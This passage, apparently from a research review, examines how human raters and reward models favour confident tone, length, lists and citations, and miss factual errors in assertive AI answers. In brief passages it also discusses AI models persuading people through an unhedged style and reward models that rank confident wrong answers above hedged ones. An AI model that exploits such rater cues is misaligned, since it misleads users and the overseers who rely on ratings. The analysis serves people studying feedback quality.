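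Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their 50 justifications, more than any other quality, while crowdworkers mentioned it in 20. Completeness was decisive for experts 12 times and for crowdworkers six. Crowdworkers were far more likely to choose an answer because it was concise or gave specific details. Xu and colleagues point out that these qualities are much easier for a non-expert to judge. A non-expert can see that an answer includes a date and a percentage, but needs knowledge or research to tell whether they are right.

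One answer about blood clots described blood thinners as if they broke up clots. An expert objected that they can't, but to a reader without medical training, the sentence looks like a helpful detail. The WebGPT crowdworkers could consult documents that the model had retrieved, and they generally judged accuracy by whether those documents supported a statement. This check covers only part of an answer and reveals little about what the answer left out.

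The two groups judged different questions, with answers from different models, so some of the gap between them may come from the material. The experts also had to write a paragraph each time, which gave them more room to mention accuracy than the crowdworkers, whose comments were optional and about a third as long. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the crowdworkers cited conciseness and specific detail more often despite writing less.

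Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both experts and crowdworkers, which is reasonable when many of the questions come from a forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". Experts in the same field disagreed with each other fairly often, usually because they gave different weight to the same qualities. But they could judge accuracy without looking everything up, an ability the crowdworkers mostly lacked.

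### Why an impression can stand in for a check

Around 1980, the psychologist Shelly Chaiken described this behaviour when she distinguished two ways people respond to a persuasive message. In systematic processing, they examine the content and weigh the arguments, while in heuristic processing they apply a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right". Systematic processing takes effort, so people do less of it when they have little motivation, time or knowledge.

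Richard Petty and John Cacioppo showed how length can serve as a rule of thumb. When an issue didn't affect people personally, a message with more arguments persuaded them more, even if the arguments were weak, but the quality of the arguments mattered more when the issue did affect them. A rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question usually has no personal stake in the issue.

Raters can apply a similar rule to confidence. In ordinary conversation, someone who gives directions to the station without hesitating is more likely to know the way than someone who says "I think", so it makes sense to trust the first person more. But the same habit can lead raters to mark down answer B for saying that the copy may well take longer than 45 hours, even though that caution is correct.

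Raters may also stop once they have found an acceptable choice. *Studies on Relevance, Ranking and Results Display* (2010) calls this satisficing, which means making a good-enough decision to save time when the best one would take more thought. The paper uses the idea to explain three preliminary studies of how people judge search results, but doesn't test it directly. Still, the idea fits the raters who stopped reading partway through an answer, and perhaps the lawyers who finished in two minutes.

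Raters can combine heuristic and systematic processing. A rater may check one claim properly and rely on an impression for the other 39. The impression can also affect judgements that should be separate, as when raters in Hosking and colleagues' study marked irrelevant answers down for factual accuracy.

### When it makes sense to follow a cue

A rater in a hurry can sensibly rely on a surface cue that usually points to the better answer, and length often does. In the study by Xu and colleagues, experts chose the longer answer in 68% of 129 pairs, while crowdworkers in two sets of WebGPT comparisons did so only 52% and 57% of the time. The experts cared about completeness, and a longer answer has more room to be complete, so they presumably weren't choosing by length itself.

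The legal study is a more extreme case because the higher-level answer was almost always the longer one. A lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have scored far better than the lawyers in the study did. This is why Yang and colleagues warn against calling the effect of length in their data a bias. But the levels came from the instructions given to the model, so the result doesn't show that longer legal work is more accurate.

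A simple calculation shows when a cue is worth following. Take the earlier pair of 500-word answers and the 15-minute timer, which left time to check about 12% of the 40 claims. Suppose that exactly one claim is false, that it decides which answer is better, and that it could be anywhere. The rater has a 12% chance of finding it and choosing correctly. The rest of the time, the rater has to follow the cue or guess:

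Chance of a correct choice = 0.12 + (0.88 × reliability of the cue)

Reliability here means the share of pairs in which the cue points to the better answer. For a guess, it is 0.5.

| Reliability of the cue | Follow the cue without checking | Check, then follow the cue | Check, then guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 74% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| 40% | 40% | 47% | 56% |

When a surface cue points to the better answer 70% of the time, a rater who follows it without checking anything does much better than one who spends nine minutes checking and then guesses. Checking before following the cue raises accuracy by only four percentage points, so a rater who is paid the same either way has little reason to check. If the cue is right less than half the time, however, following it is worse than guessing, and raters are unlikely to notice because they seldom learn which of their choices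 were wrong.

A cue can become less reliable when it takes little effort to produce. A person who writes 900 organised words about online backups has probably spent some time on the subject, so length and structure are evidence of effort and perhaps of knowledge. An AI model can produce the same headings and table in seconds, whether or not the copying time it gives is right. If training then rewards the model for the cue itself, the cue can become an even weaker sign of quality.

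Reliability also depends on which answers raters compare. When one answer comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, the better answer may well be the longer and more confident one. Answers from versions of the same model may be equally polished, and the remaining difference in length may be unrelated to which one contains the error.

The usefulness of length as a cue also depends on what raters are asked to judge. Length can be a fair guide to whether an answer is complete but a poor guide to whether it is true, since every added claim could be wrong. A rater who gives one overall verdict may reasonably use length to judge completeness and still reward an answer that contains a false statement.

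Even when length is a reliable cue, a rater who chooses by it adds very little to what the developer could already measure with a simple program that counts words and headings. Raters are most useful when the cue favours the worse answer, as in the backup example, but a rater who relies on the cue gets those pairs wrong. Hiring more raters won't fix this if they all follow the same cue, because their mistakes will all favour the same kind of answer, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels.

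## Confident tone and missed factual errors

In the backup example, answer A flatly states a wrong copying time, while answer B gives the right time and warns that the copy may take longer. A rater who takes the flat statement as a sign of knowledge will probably miss the mistake. To test whether raters behave this way, Hosking and colleagues had AI models write answers in different tones, then compared the errors raters reported with those the researchers found when they checked a sample themselves. Raters reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, but by the researchers' count, these answers were about twice as likely as cautious ones to contain one.

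### How the study varied the tone

In both stages of the study, AI models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions from the website wikiHow. For the first stage, the researchers listed ten errors that almost any answer should avoid. Four concern content: stating something false, misrepresenting the request, self-contradiction and going off topic. The others are refusing a reasonable request, repetition, ignoring a required format or length, bad grammar or spelling, harmful or offensive material, and acting like a person, for instance by offering to make a phone call.

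For the second stage, the researchers added an instruction to some of the requests and hid the instructions from the raters. They told the model either to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple language, or to use complex language. The other requests had no added instruction. Five models wrote 1,500 answers in all.

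One group marked errors, another scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Nobody could be in more than one group. The separation matters because looking for errors changes how people score. The raters who marked errors also gave an overall score, and in the first stage their scores tracked the errors more closely than the scores of raters who had never seen the list did.

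The assertiveness ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, but the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Refusals are hard to judge for accuracy, so Hosking and colleagues left them out of their main results. Including them didn't change the conclusions much. They also dropped harm, grammar and acting like a person from this stage because these errors were very rare, which left seven error types.

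Changing a model's tone might also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers compared the raters' labels with their own expert labels.

### How many factual errors the raters caught

The table gives the share of answers that raters and experts each marked as factually wrong. The last column is the raters' figure divided by the experts' figure.

| Instruction to the model | Marked wrong by raters | Marked wrong by experts | Most that raters can have caught |
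|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The experts' error rate implies that 246 out of 1,000 assertive answers contain a factual error, and raters would flag 22. If all 22 flags were right, raters would catch 9% of the wrong answers. Some flags are surely false alarms, so the true share is probably lower. The raters' false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers they accepted, was therefore at least 91% for assertive answers, compared with 79% with no added instruction and 43% with the cautious instruction.

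These figures are rough because the 300 expert labels for each error type come to about 60 per instruction, before removing refusals. The percentages from these labels fit 14 wrong answers out of 57 for the assertive instruction and 6 out of 48 for the cautious one. Two more or two fewer errors would move the cautious figure from 57% to as low as 43% or as high as 85%, while the assertive figure would stay between 8% and 10%. The order of the two is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

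The figures also reflect group judgments. In the first stage, four raters judged each answer and the majority view counted. The second stage worked similarly. The other raters could therefore outvote one who had spotted a mistake, so individual raters may have noticed more errors than the table suggests.

The 57% for cautious answers probably overstates how well raters spotted errors. A rater who distrusts a nervous-sounding answer may mark it as false without finding an error, and each such flag raises the figure. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual statements, which gave raters less to check, so some of the improvement may come from length.

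In this study, raters missed more factual errors when answers were assertive, but not when the language was complex. They reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the experts found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

Tone also seemed to matter for errors that a rater can find without looking anything up. To see whether an answer misrepresents the request, a rater only has to compare the two. Experts found this error in 19.3% of assertive answers and raters reported it in 2.6%, so raters caught at most 13% of cases. They caught at most 33% with no added instruction and 58% in cautious answers. Repetition is even easier to spot, but experts found it in 10.5% of assertive answers and raters in 1.2%. Raters apparently skipped lookups and also read the assertive answers less critically.

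### Less than three minutes per pair

Raters earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors, and Hosking and colleagues report a median of more than £13 an hour across their experiments. The implied time is:

£0.60 ÷ £13 per hour = 0.046 hours, or about 2 minutes 46 seconds

If the error task paid about as well per hour as the other tasks, the typical rater took less time than that, because median hourly pay was above £13. This is close to the three minutes that some of Google's contract raters reportedly had.

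In those 2 minutes 46 seconds, a second-stage rater had to read the request, which could include a whole news article, and two answers. The rater also had to make 14 yes-or-no judgements about errors, score both answers and pass two attention checks. Raters were also asked to check the facts on Wikipedia or Google. At an average reading speed, reading about 660 words would take all of that time. A two-minute lookup would leave 46 seconds for everything else, so most raters can't have looked up more than one or two claims per pair.

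With so little time, it's unsurprising that raters missed most of the errors. But the pay was the same whatever the tone, so lack of time alone can't explain why they missed more in assertive answers. A likely explanation is that raters who couldn't check the answers relied on tone instead. The study can't confirm this because it never varied the time. Raters would need a generous time allowance to test whether tone has less effect when people can check properly.

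Another reason for caution is that the researchers who served as experts had a hypothesis about the result. The raters were also ordinary crowdworkers, and Hosking and colleagues think trained, well-motivated raters would do better. Newer models' mistakes may be harder or easier to spot.

Recent work on summaries suggests that missed errors are not limited to that study. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used five AI judges to check, sentence by sentence, summaries that human raters had labelled as faithful to a source document. In four datasets, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries. A manual review of a sample confirmed that raters had passed genuine errors, including invented content and overstatement. The raters could check the summaries against the source document without searching the web. The paper doesn't isolate tone, so it supports only the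 finding that people approve texts with a false sentence in them.

### Tone and the overall score

Assertive answers also received higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. Answers written under the cautious instruction scored worst.

A correlation doesn't show which way the influence runs. Raters may like an answer because it sounds sure, or it may sound more assertive to them because it is good in other ways. But the hidden instructions changed the tone on purpose, and the scores changed with it, so tone probably had some influence. The instructions may also have changed the substance, since a model told to act as if it doesn't know the topic may leave out useful material.

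Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did, but their estimate covers only errors that raters noticed and reported. Raters are less likely to notice a mistake in a confident answer, and even when they do notice it, it lowers the score relatively little.

### Confidence and doubt in preference labels

These scores were for single answers, and tone might affect comparisons differently because a rater can compare a confident answer with a doubtful one. Several teams have studied tone in large sets of preference labels. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined training datasets and concluded that human raters were biased against answers expressing uncertainty.

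*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) found the same tendency in votes on 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from the summer of 2024. An AI model marked which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers measured how well this predicted the vote, on a scale from −1 to 1. Confident statements scored 0.10, and admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05.

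Both effects are small, but factual correctness scored only 0.11, so voters favoured confidence about as strongly as accuracy. This comparison may be unreliable because the same AI model judged which answer was more correct, and a confident tone could have misled it too. An answer that is both correct and confident also adds to both scores, and the method can't separate the two traits' influence on the vote.

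*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found a penalty for doubt in some datasets even after controlling for length, which matters because confident answers might be longer. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, an answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question was 14 percentage points less likely to win. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer was 8 points more likely to win.

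The pattern didn't hold in every dataset. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contentious subjects, answers that asserted definitive opinions were 8 points less likely to win. In Community Alignment, another dataset about values, answers that gave a firm recommendation did not differ significantly in win rate from answers that said it depended on the person. This is reasonable, because people who ask about abortion or religion may well want a balanced reply, while people who ask for practical help want an answer.

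The HH-RLHF result is also weaker evidence of a problem than it first appears, because it combines hedging with deflecting. A hedge is wording that signals doubt, such as "I think" or "it may be". An answer that hedges can still be useful, as answer B is, but one that deflects doesn't help the user. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers as far as they could, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when one of two confident answers is false.

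AI judges can instead favour hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyses a dataset in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, rated answers about pictures. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones, and the phrase "appears to" was nearly twice as common. Descriptions of pictures often should hedge, so the subject may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge can't assume that tone will stop affecting ratings, or that the judge will prefer the same tone as humans.

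### Reward models that mark down a hedge

Researchers can also test directly whether reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models the same answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions covered mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

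For a reward model that can tell right from wrong on such questions, they argue, the best order is:

1. a correct answer, stated plainly
2. a correct answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer, stated plainly

An unhedged wrong answer is the worst kind of answer because it gives the reader no warning, yet all five reward models preferred it to a hedged wrong answer. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

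The test changes only the wording, so differences in length or content can't explain much of the result. It doesn't show where the preference came from, and hurried raters are only one possible source. The section on what models learn covers how such preferences affect a chatbot.

### What doubt does to the people who read it

Studies of chatbot users help explain why raters might respond to tone, although users, unlike raters, see one answer at a time and aren't paid to check it. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people obscure questions about capital cities and showed them only the beginning of an AI model's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". The participants then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt.

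They also relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. In this experiment, an answer could win people's trust just by expressing no doubt, so answer A's "five and a half hours" may work as well on a rater as "I'm completely certain that it will take five and a half hours".

The effect of a hedge depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants a similar task and found that they were more likely to rely on an answer that expressed doubt in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers commonly soften statements out of habit, so "I think" conveys less doubt in Japanese. If a company collects labels in several languages, the same hedge could lower raters' opinion of an answer more in one language than in another.

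A confident tone may also help AI models persuade people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a human or an AI model tried to influence their answers. The human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than the AI models did. The paper suggests that the models' confident style made them more convincing, which is plausible, but the humans and models also differed in other ways.

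Hedges can put people off correct answers as well as wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an AI model hedged when its own estimates indicated uncertainty. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of correct answers with an unnecessary hedge fell from 87% to 49%. Only 13 correct answers had an unnecessary hedge, and the differences between the two conditions were not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, people were reacting to the hedge itself and not to any mistake they had found.

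More detailed warnings don't necessarily help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on AI-assisted decisions, found that marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI model more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertainty at the level of relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, because they relied on the marks much as a hurried rater relies on tone.

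The effect of confident wording is much harder to find in ordinary conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's claim or recommendation. They calculated the ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who carried on without asking. This ratio was 10% higher after answers with hedges and 4% lower after answers with confident wording, though chance could easily have produced the 4% difference. Users were slightly more likely to dispute a confident answer.

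If confident wording strongly discouraged people from questioning answers, a dataset this large should probably show it. But the data include only what users typed next, so someone who checked the claim in another tab and moved on would count as having accepted it. The study also compares different answers to different questions, and people may dispute confident statements more because such statements are clearer and so easier to contradict. The result is a good reason not to assume that findings from trivia games apply to every setting, but it doesn't show what raters do when they have to choose between two answers.

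### How good a guide tone is to accuracy

Answers that sound sure are right somewhat more often than answers that sound doubtful. In tests of nine models from 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that 53% of answers expressing certainty were correct, against 32% of answers expressing doubt. Rathi and colleagues told three models from 2024 to express certainty or doubt in their answers. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, and two Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or doubtful. GPT-4o's most confident answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

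*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gives more recent figures for hedges that models add unprompted. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge does indicate a higher chance of error. But most wrong answers had no hedge. Models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

From these two rates we can estimate how far tone would get a rater who compares one right answer with one wrong one. Suppose that whether one answer hedges has no bearing on whether the other does:

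- Only the wrong answer hedges in 0.247 × 0.889, or 22% of pairs. Tone points to the right answer.
- Only the right answer hedges in 0.111 × 0.753, or 8% of pairs. Tone points to the wrong answer.
- Both hedge or neither does in the remaining 70%. The rater has to guess.

A rater who always picks the answer without a hedge, and guesses when there is no difference, will be right in 22% + 35%, or about 57%, of pairs, which is barely better than chance. This estimate assumes that no one has told the models what tone to use. When Hosking and colleagues imposed the tone, the assertive answers were wrong more often than the cautious ones, so a rater following this rule would have done worse than chance on facts.

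## Length, formatting and the look of thoroughness

Raters may have good reason to prefer a longer answer, because it is often more complete, whereas always picking the more confident answer does little better than chance on accuracy. In most large sets of labels, raters prefer the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, and they tend to reject obvious padding. Their preference for lists is much stronger. There is far less evidence on whether the answers they prefer for length or layout are also more accurate.

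### Reversing which legal answer was longer

The legal study described earlier is the most direct test of length. Yang and colleagues had asked Claude Opus 4.6 for answers at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions varied depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance together. The better answers were also longer, and a typical excellent answer was about twice as long as an intermediate one. Because quality and length almost always rose together, we can't tell from the lawyers' preference for the higher-level answers which of the two they were responding to.

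To separate the two, the researchers kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one. The new version had the same quality instructions but a much higher word count:

Target length = (2 × length of the excellent answer) − length of the old weaker answer

If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 900, the new weaker answer would have about 2,100. The gap would still be 600 words, but the weaker answer would be the longer one. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, all of which they had already judged in their original form.

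| Excellent answer compared with | Chosen in the original pairs | Chosen after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answer (180 pairs) | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good answer (120 pairs) | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Once the excellent answer was the shorter of the two, it lost more often than it won. Yang and colleagues estimate the part that length played by assuming that the reversal changed nothing else. Being longer then helps the excellent answer by some amount, L, and being shorter hurts it by the same amount, while its other advantages, Q, stay the same:

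Original pairs: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

Reversed pairs: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. The excellent answer's original lead over an even split was 20.3 points, so about 66% of the lead is associated with length. The estimate is imprecise because there were only twelve lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

Yang and colleagues warn against treating the whole 66% as bias. Good legal work deals with unusual cases and competing readings, which takes space. The longer versions of the weaker answers may also have contained more useful analysis than the originals, which would be a sound reason for the lawyers to prefer them. But the estimate could also understate how much the lawyers favoured length, because a model that has to fill 2,100 words at an "intermediate" level may pad, and the padding may have put some of them off.

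After the reversal, the lawyers chose the longer answer 56% of the time, down from about 70%, so length was not the only thing that affected their choices.

The size of the length gap made little difference in the original study. The lawyers chose the higher-level answer in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and in 65.7% of those with the largest (962 words or more). Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer rather than how much longer it was. A lawyer who glances at two documents and notices which looks fuller would behave this way.

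### Padding that adds almost nothing

The legal experiment changed the content along with the length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to change one feature at a time. They had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Arena. The model then lengthened each answer while changing nothing else, and shortened that long version again. People compared the two rewritten versions. Because both had been rewritten, any odd phrasing this introduced was less likely to favor one of them.

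Three raters from Prolific judged each pair, and the majority decided. They had near-perfect approval ratings and had passed Prolific's test for AI tasks. They could call a tie, and they had to explain their choice. They were paid $1 per pair at a rate of $15 an hour, which works out to four minutes per pair, more than some of Google's contract raters reportedly had.

The majority chose the longer version in only 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear winner (33.7%), which is well below half even for such a small sample. The judges often disagreed, though, and the agreement figures imply that all three made the same choice in only about 16% of the 89 pairs.

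These raters disliked padding, while the lawyers tended to prefer longer answers. A likely reason is that the longer legal answers added new material. The lawyers were also reading long documents quickly, which makes padding harder to notice. The studies differ in too many other ways to tell which of these reasons matters more.

The rewrites also differed from the originals in more than length. In one example, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words. It gains a few details about jogging and stress hormones, but it also replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". People may have rejected such versions because they were badly written, not because they were long. The result is good evidence that people don't like length for its own sake, but it doesn't show that they would resist a long, well-written answer with little in it.

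### How often the longer answer wins

Controlled experiments are small, so researchers also look for a preference for length in large sets of existing labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) used an AI model to propose simple rules that might explain people's choices. For each rule, a model then noted which answer in each pair the rule favoured, if either, and the researchers counted how often this matched the human label.

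One rule was to choose the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to about 97% of pairs in both Arena and PRISM, the dataset of conversations on contentious subjects. Where it applied, it matched 57.1% of the labels in Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. On AlpacaEval, a smaller set in which four people judged each pair, it matched 52.2%.

Guessing would match 50%, so a rule that matches 57% is a weak one. Suppose that some raters simply pick the longer answer and that everyone else's choices have nothing to do with length. The rule would then match all of the first group's labels and half of the rest. To reach 57%, the first group would need to cast only 14% of the labels:

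0.14 + (0.86 × 0.5) = 0.57

A slight preference shared by nearly all raters could produce the same figure. Findeis and colleagues stress that a rule can match people's choices even if nobody used it. For example, a rater who wanted a fuller explanation would give the same label as one impressed by the amount of text.

Other datasets show an even smaller effect. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers were on average about three words longer than the rejected ones, and length alone could not distinguish them. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), people preferred the longer reply in 52.9% of test pairs. An earlier version of that analysis used only 500 pairs and found that the rejected replies were longer on average, which can easily happen in a small sample when the effect is this small.

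| Comparison | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Legal answers, original pairs (Yang and colleagues) | about 67% |
| PRISM (Findeis and colleagues) | 58% |
| Arena votes (Findeis and colleagues) | 57% |
| Legal answers after the reversal (Yang and colleagues) | 56% |
| Chatbot replies (*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*) | 53% |
| AlpacaEval (Findeis and colleagues) | 52% |
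| The same answer with padding (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | 34% |

The figures from Findeis and colleagues are based on an AI model's classification of which answer was too long, not on exact word counts. Still, the table gives little support to the idea that raters mostly choose by length. That idea also fits poorly with the responses of the crowdworkers described earlier, who often gave conciseness as a reason for their choice.

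### Who wants longer answers, and how long

Average ratings can hide opposite preferences among raters. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the same opening message, so the researchers could compare how one person rated different answers to the same request. They also controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

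Of the twelve features the researchers measured, length had the strongest link to ratings. An answer that was one standard deviation longer, a typical amount of variation among answers to the same message, scored 5.6 points higher. Similarity to the prompt came next, at 3.7 points, and lists and headings added 1.9 points. These differences are modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest ratings in a conversation. Together, the twelve features raised the share of that variation the researchers could explain from 19.5% to 25.6%.

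The answers people rated in late 2023 were very short by today's standards. The median answer had 57 words, about a tenth of the average on Arena. In their written comments, 24% of people asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Both figures are probably too low, because the program that searched the comments missed most of the less direct requests.

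People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. This held when Chen and colleagues looked only at requests made before the conversation being rated. At least part of the effect of length in this data is therefore a preference that people can state. Developers can reasonably want their models to learn such a preference, provided it doesn't replace a judgement about accuracy.

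Raters may well treat length as a sign that an answer is factual. After each conversation, people rated the answer they had preferred on several qualities. The longer it was compared with the alternatives, the more "factual and informative" they found it. The density of names and numbers, a rough measure of concrete detail, had almost no link to this rating. The effect of length was small, and a longer answer with the same density does contain more information. But the question combined "factual" with "informative", and a longer answer should only be more informative, not more factual.

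Raters' preference for longer answers also seems to have a limit. In Hosking and colleagues' study, quality scores rose with length at first and then fell. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared answers in several languages, found that people slightly favoured the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The paper suggests that some of the longest answers may have contained gibberish, because models at the time were weak in some languages, in which case raters were reading enough to notice it.

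A preference for a 100-word answer over a 50-word one is weak evidence of how a rater would choose between 600 words and 1,200. The 100-word answer may be the only one of its pair with enough detail to be useful, while the 600-word and 1,200-word answers may both have more than enough. The extra reading time also differs. At an average speed, 50 more words take about 13 seconds to read and 600 more take two and a half minutes, not counting any time spent checking them.

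### Lists and headings

The preference for structure is stronger and more consistent than the preference for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with lists, comparing a more structured version of each answer with a plainer one. A majority of the three judges chose the structured version in close to 90% of pairs. The judges also agreed with each other more than they had about length. All three appear, from the figures, to have made the same choice in about 42% of pairs.

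Existing labels show a weaker version of the same preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from Skywork, a preference dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, it won 65.5% of the time. Findeis and colleagues tested a rule favouring numbered lists and found that, where it applied, it matched 62% of Arena labels, 72% of PRISM labels and 73% of AlpacaEval labels. The rule applied to far fewer pairs than the one about length, from 12% of AlpacaEval to 46% of Arena, because in most pairs either both answers had a numbered list or neither did.

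Choosing an answer for its layout is not always a bias. If two answers contain the same information, the one that is easier to follow is better. The office manager in the backup example asked for a plan and a checklist, and a checklist written as a paragraph would be a poor one.

A preference for lists becomes a problem when the answers differ in content, which this experiment was designed to rule out. The 90% preference for lists it found therefore doesn't tell us how often a list would make up for a false statement. Raters who would always choose the better layout when nothing else differed might still reject it as soon as they found an error, but they see the layout immediately and have to look for the error.

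The drop from 90% to 65.5% suggests that layout matters less when answers also differ in other ways, although the two figures come from different questions and different people. The PRISM ratings also fit this, since lists and headings went with only slightly higher ratings for helpfulness. They went with slightly higher ratings for creativity too, which is harder to justify, so a tidy layout may improve people's opinion of qualities unrelated to it.

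### Technical language and broad coverage

Jargon had the opposite effect. When GPT-4o rewrote an answer in specialist language, the majority preferred it to the plain version in only 20.9% of pairs. Most of the raters were judging on behalf of someone who had asked an everyday question, and a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" doesn't help someone who wants to know whether exercise is good for them.

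Yet in the Skywork examples, when only one answer used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Jargon may do better there because technical questions often need technical terms, and a model that uses them properly may know more about the subject. Hosking and colleagues' experts likewise found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language than in simple language. The controlled rewrites removed that advantage by adding specialist words to answers that didn't need them.

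A simple count of winning answers would therefore suggest that people like jargon, while the experiment suggests that they dislike it when it serves no purpose, and both can be true. Every estimate of the effect of length based on existing labels has the same problem, because longer answers also tend to differ from shorter ones in content.

An answer can also look thorough by touching on many points without explaining any of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with questions about AI research. One version of each answer listed many aspects of the topic in general terms, while the other covered fewer points in more depth at about the same length. The reward models in the study chose the broad version about 61% of the time, and the judges chose it much less often.

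The judges in this part were three of the researchers, who knew the subject and the purpose of the test, so their choices don't show what a hurried non-specialist would do. Crowdsourced labels do offer some support. Findeis and colleagues tested a rule that favoured "overly general and vague" answers, and people chose the other answer in about 73% of the Arena pairs and 74% of the PRISM pairs where the rule applied. People evidently dislike vagueness when it is obvious. An answer that only seems specific is harder to catch, because the rater has to know the subject or look something up.

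### Citations and other signs of research

A citation shows raters where to check a claim, but a rater in a hurry may treat it as proof. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of votes on AI models that search the web, users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims.

Suppose answer A in the backup example had linked its figure of five and a half hours to a web page about upload speeds that didn't support it. The link would make the figure look researched, and a rater would have to open the page and read the relevant part to find the problem. If each answer in a pair had ten citations, a rater could count them in a few seconds, but checking them at a minute each would take 20 minutes, longer than almost any of the time allowances described earlier.

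Unlike length, citations can make checking quicker. A rater with time for three checks will get through them faster if the answer gives the exact page. So it makes sense to reward an answer for citing sources, as long as someone opens at least a few of them.

Concern about well-presented wrong answers dates back to the first popular chatbots. In *Who Answers It Better?*, Kabir and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers written by people. Hosking and colleagues report that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, but people still preferred them to the human ones 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues attributed this to a wordy, chatty style. However, people preferred the human answers in most comparisons, and the two percentages don't show how many of the ChatGPT answers people preferred were wrong.

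In the same year, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained cheaper models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Crowdworkers rated these models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but automatic tests showed that the models had barely improved on tasks their training examples didn't cover. They had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and the raters had largely missed the difference. The models are long out of date, but the finding shows how a developer relying on human ratings alone could have concluded that a weak model had nearly caught up with a strong one.

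More recently, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than the losing ones, and that preference was negatively related to scores on the criteria that matter most for safety. This doesn't prove that length caused the choices, but it shows that the longer, more popular answer can be the less safe one.

### Separating merit from bias

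If length often goes with quality, a developer can't fix the problem by marking down long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers made reward models rely less on length. The models then failed more than twice as often on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

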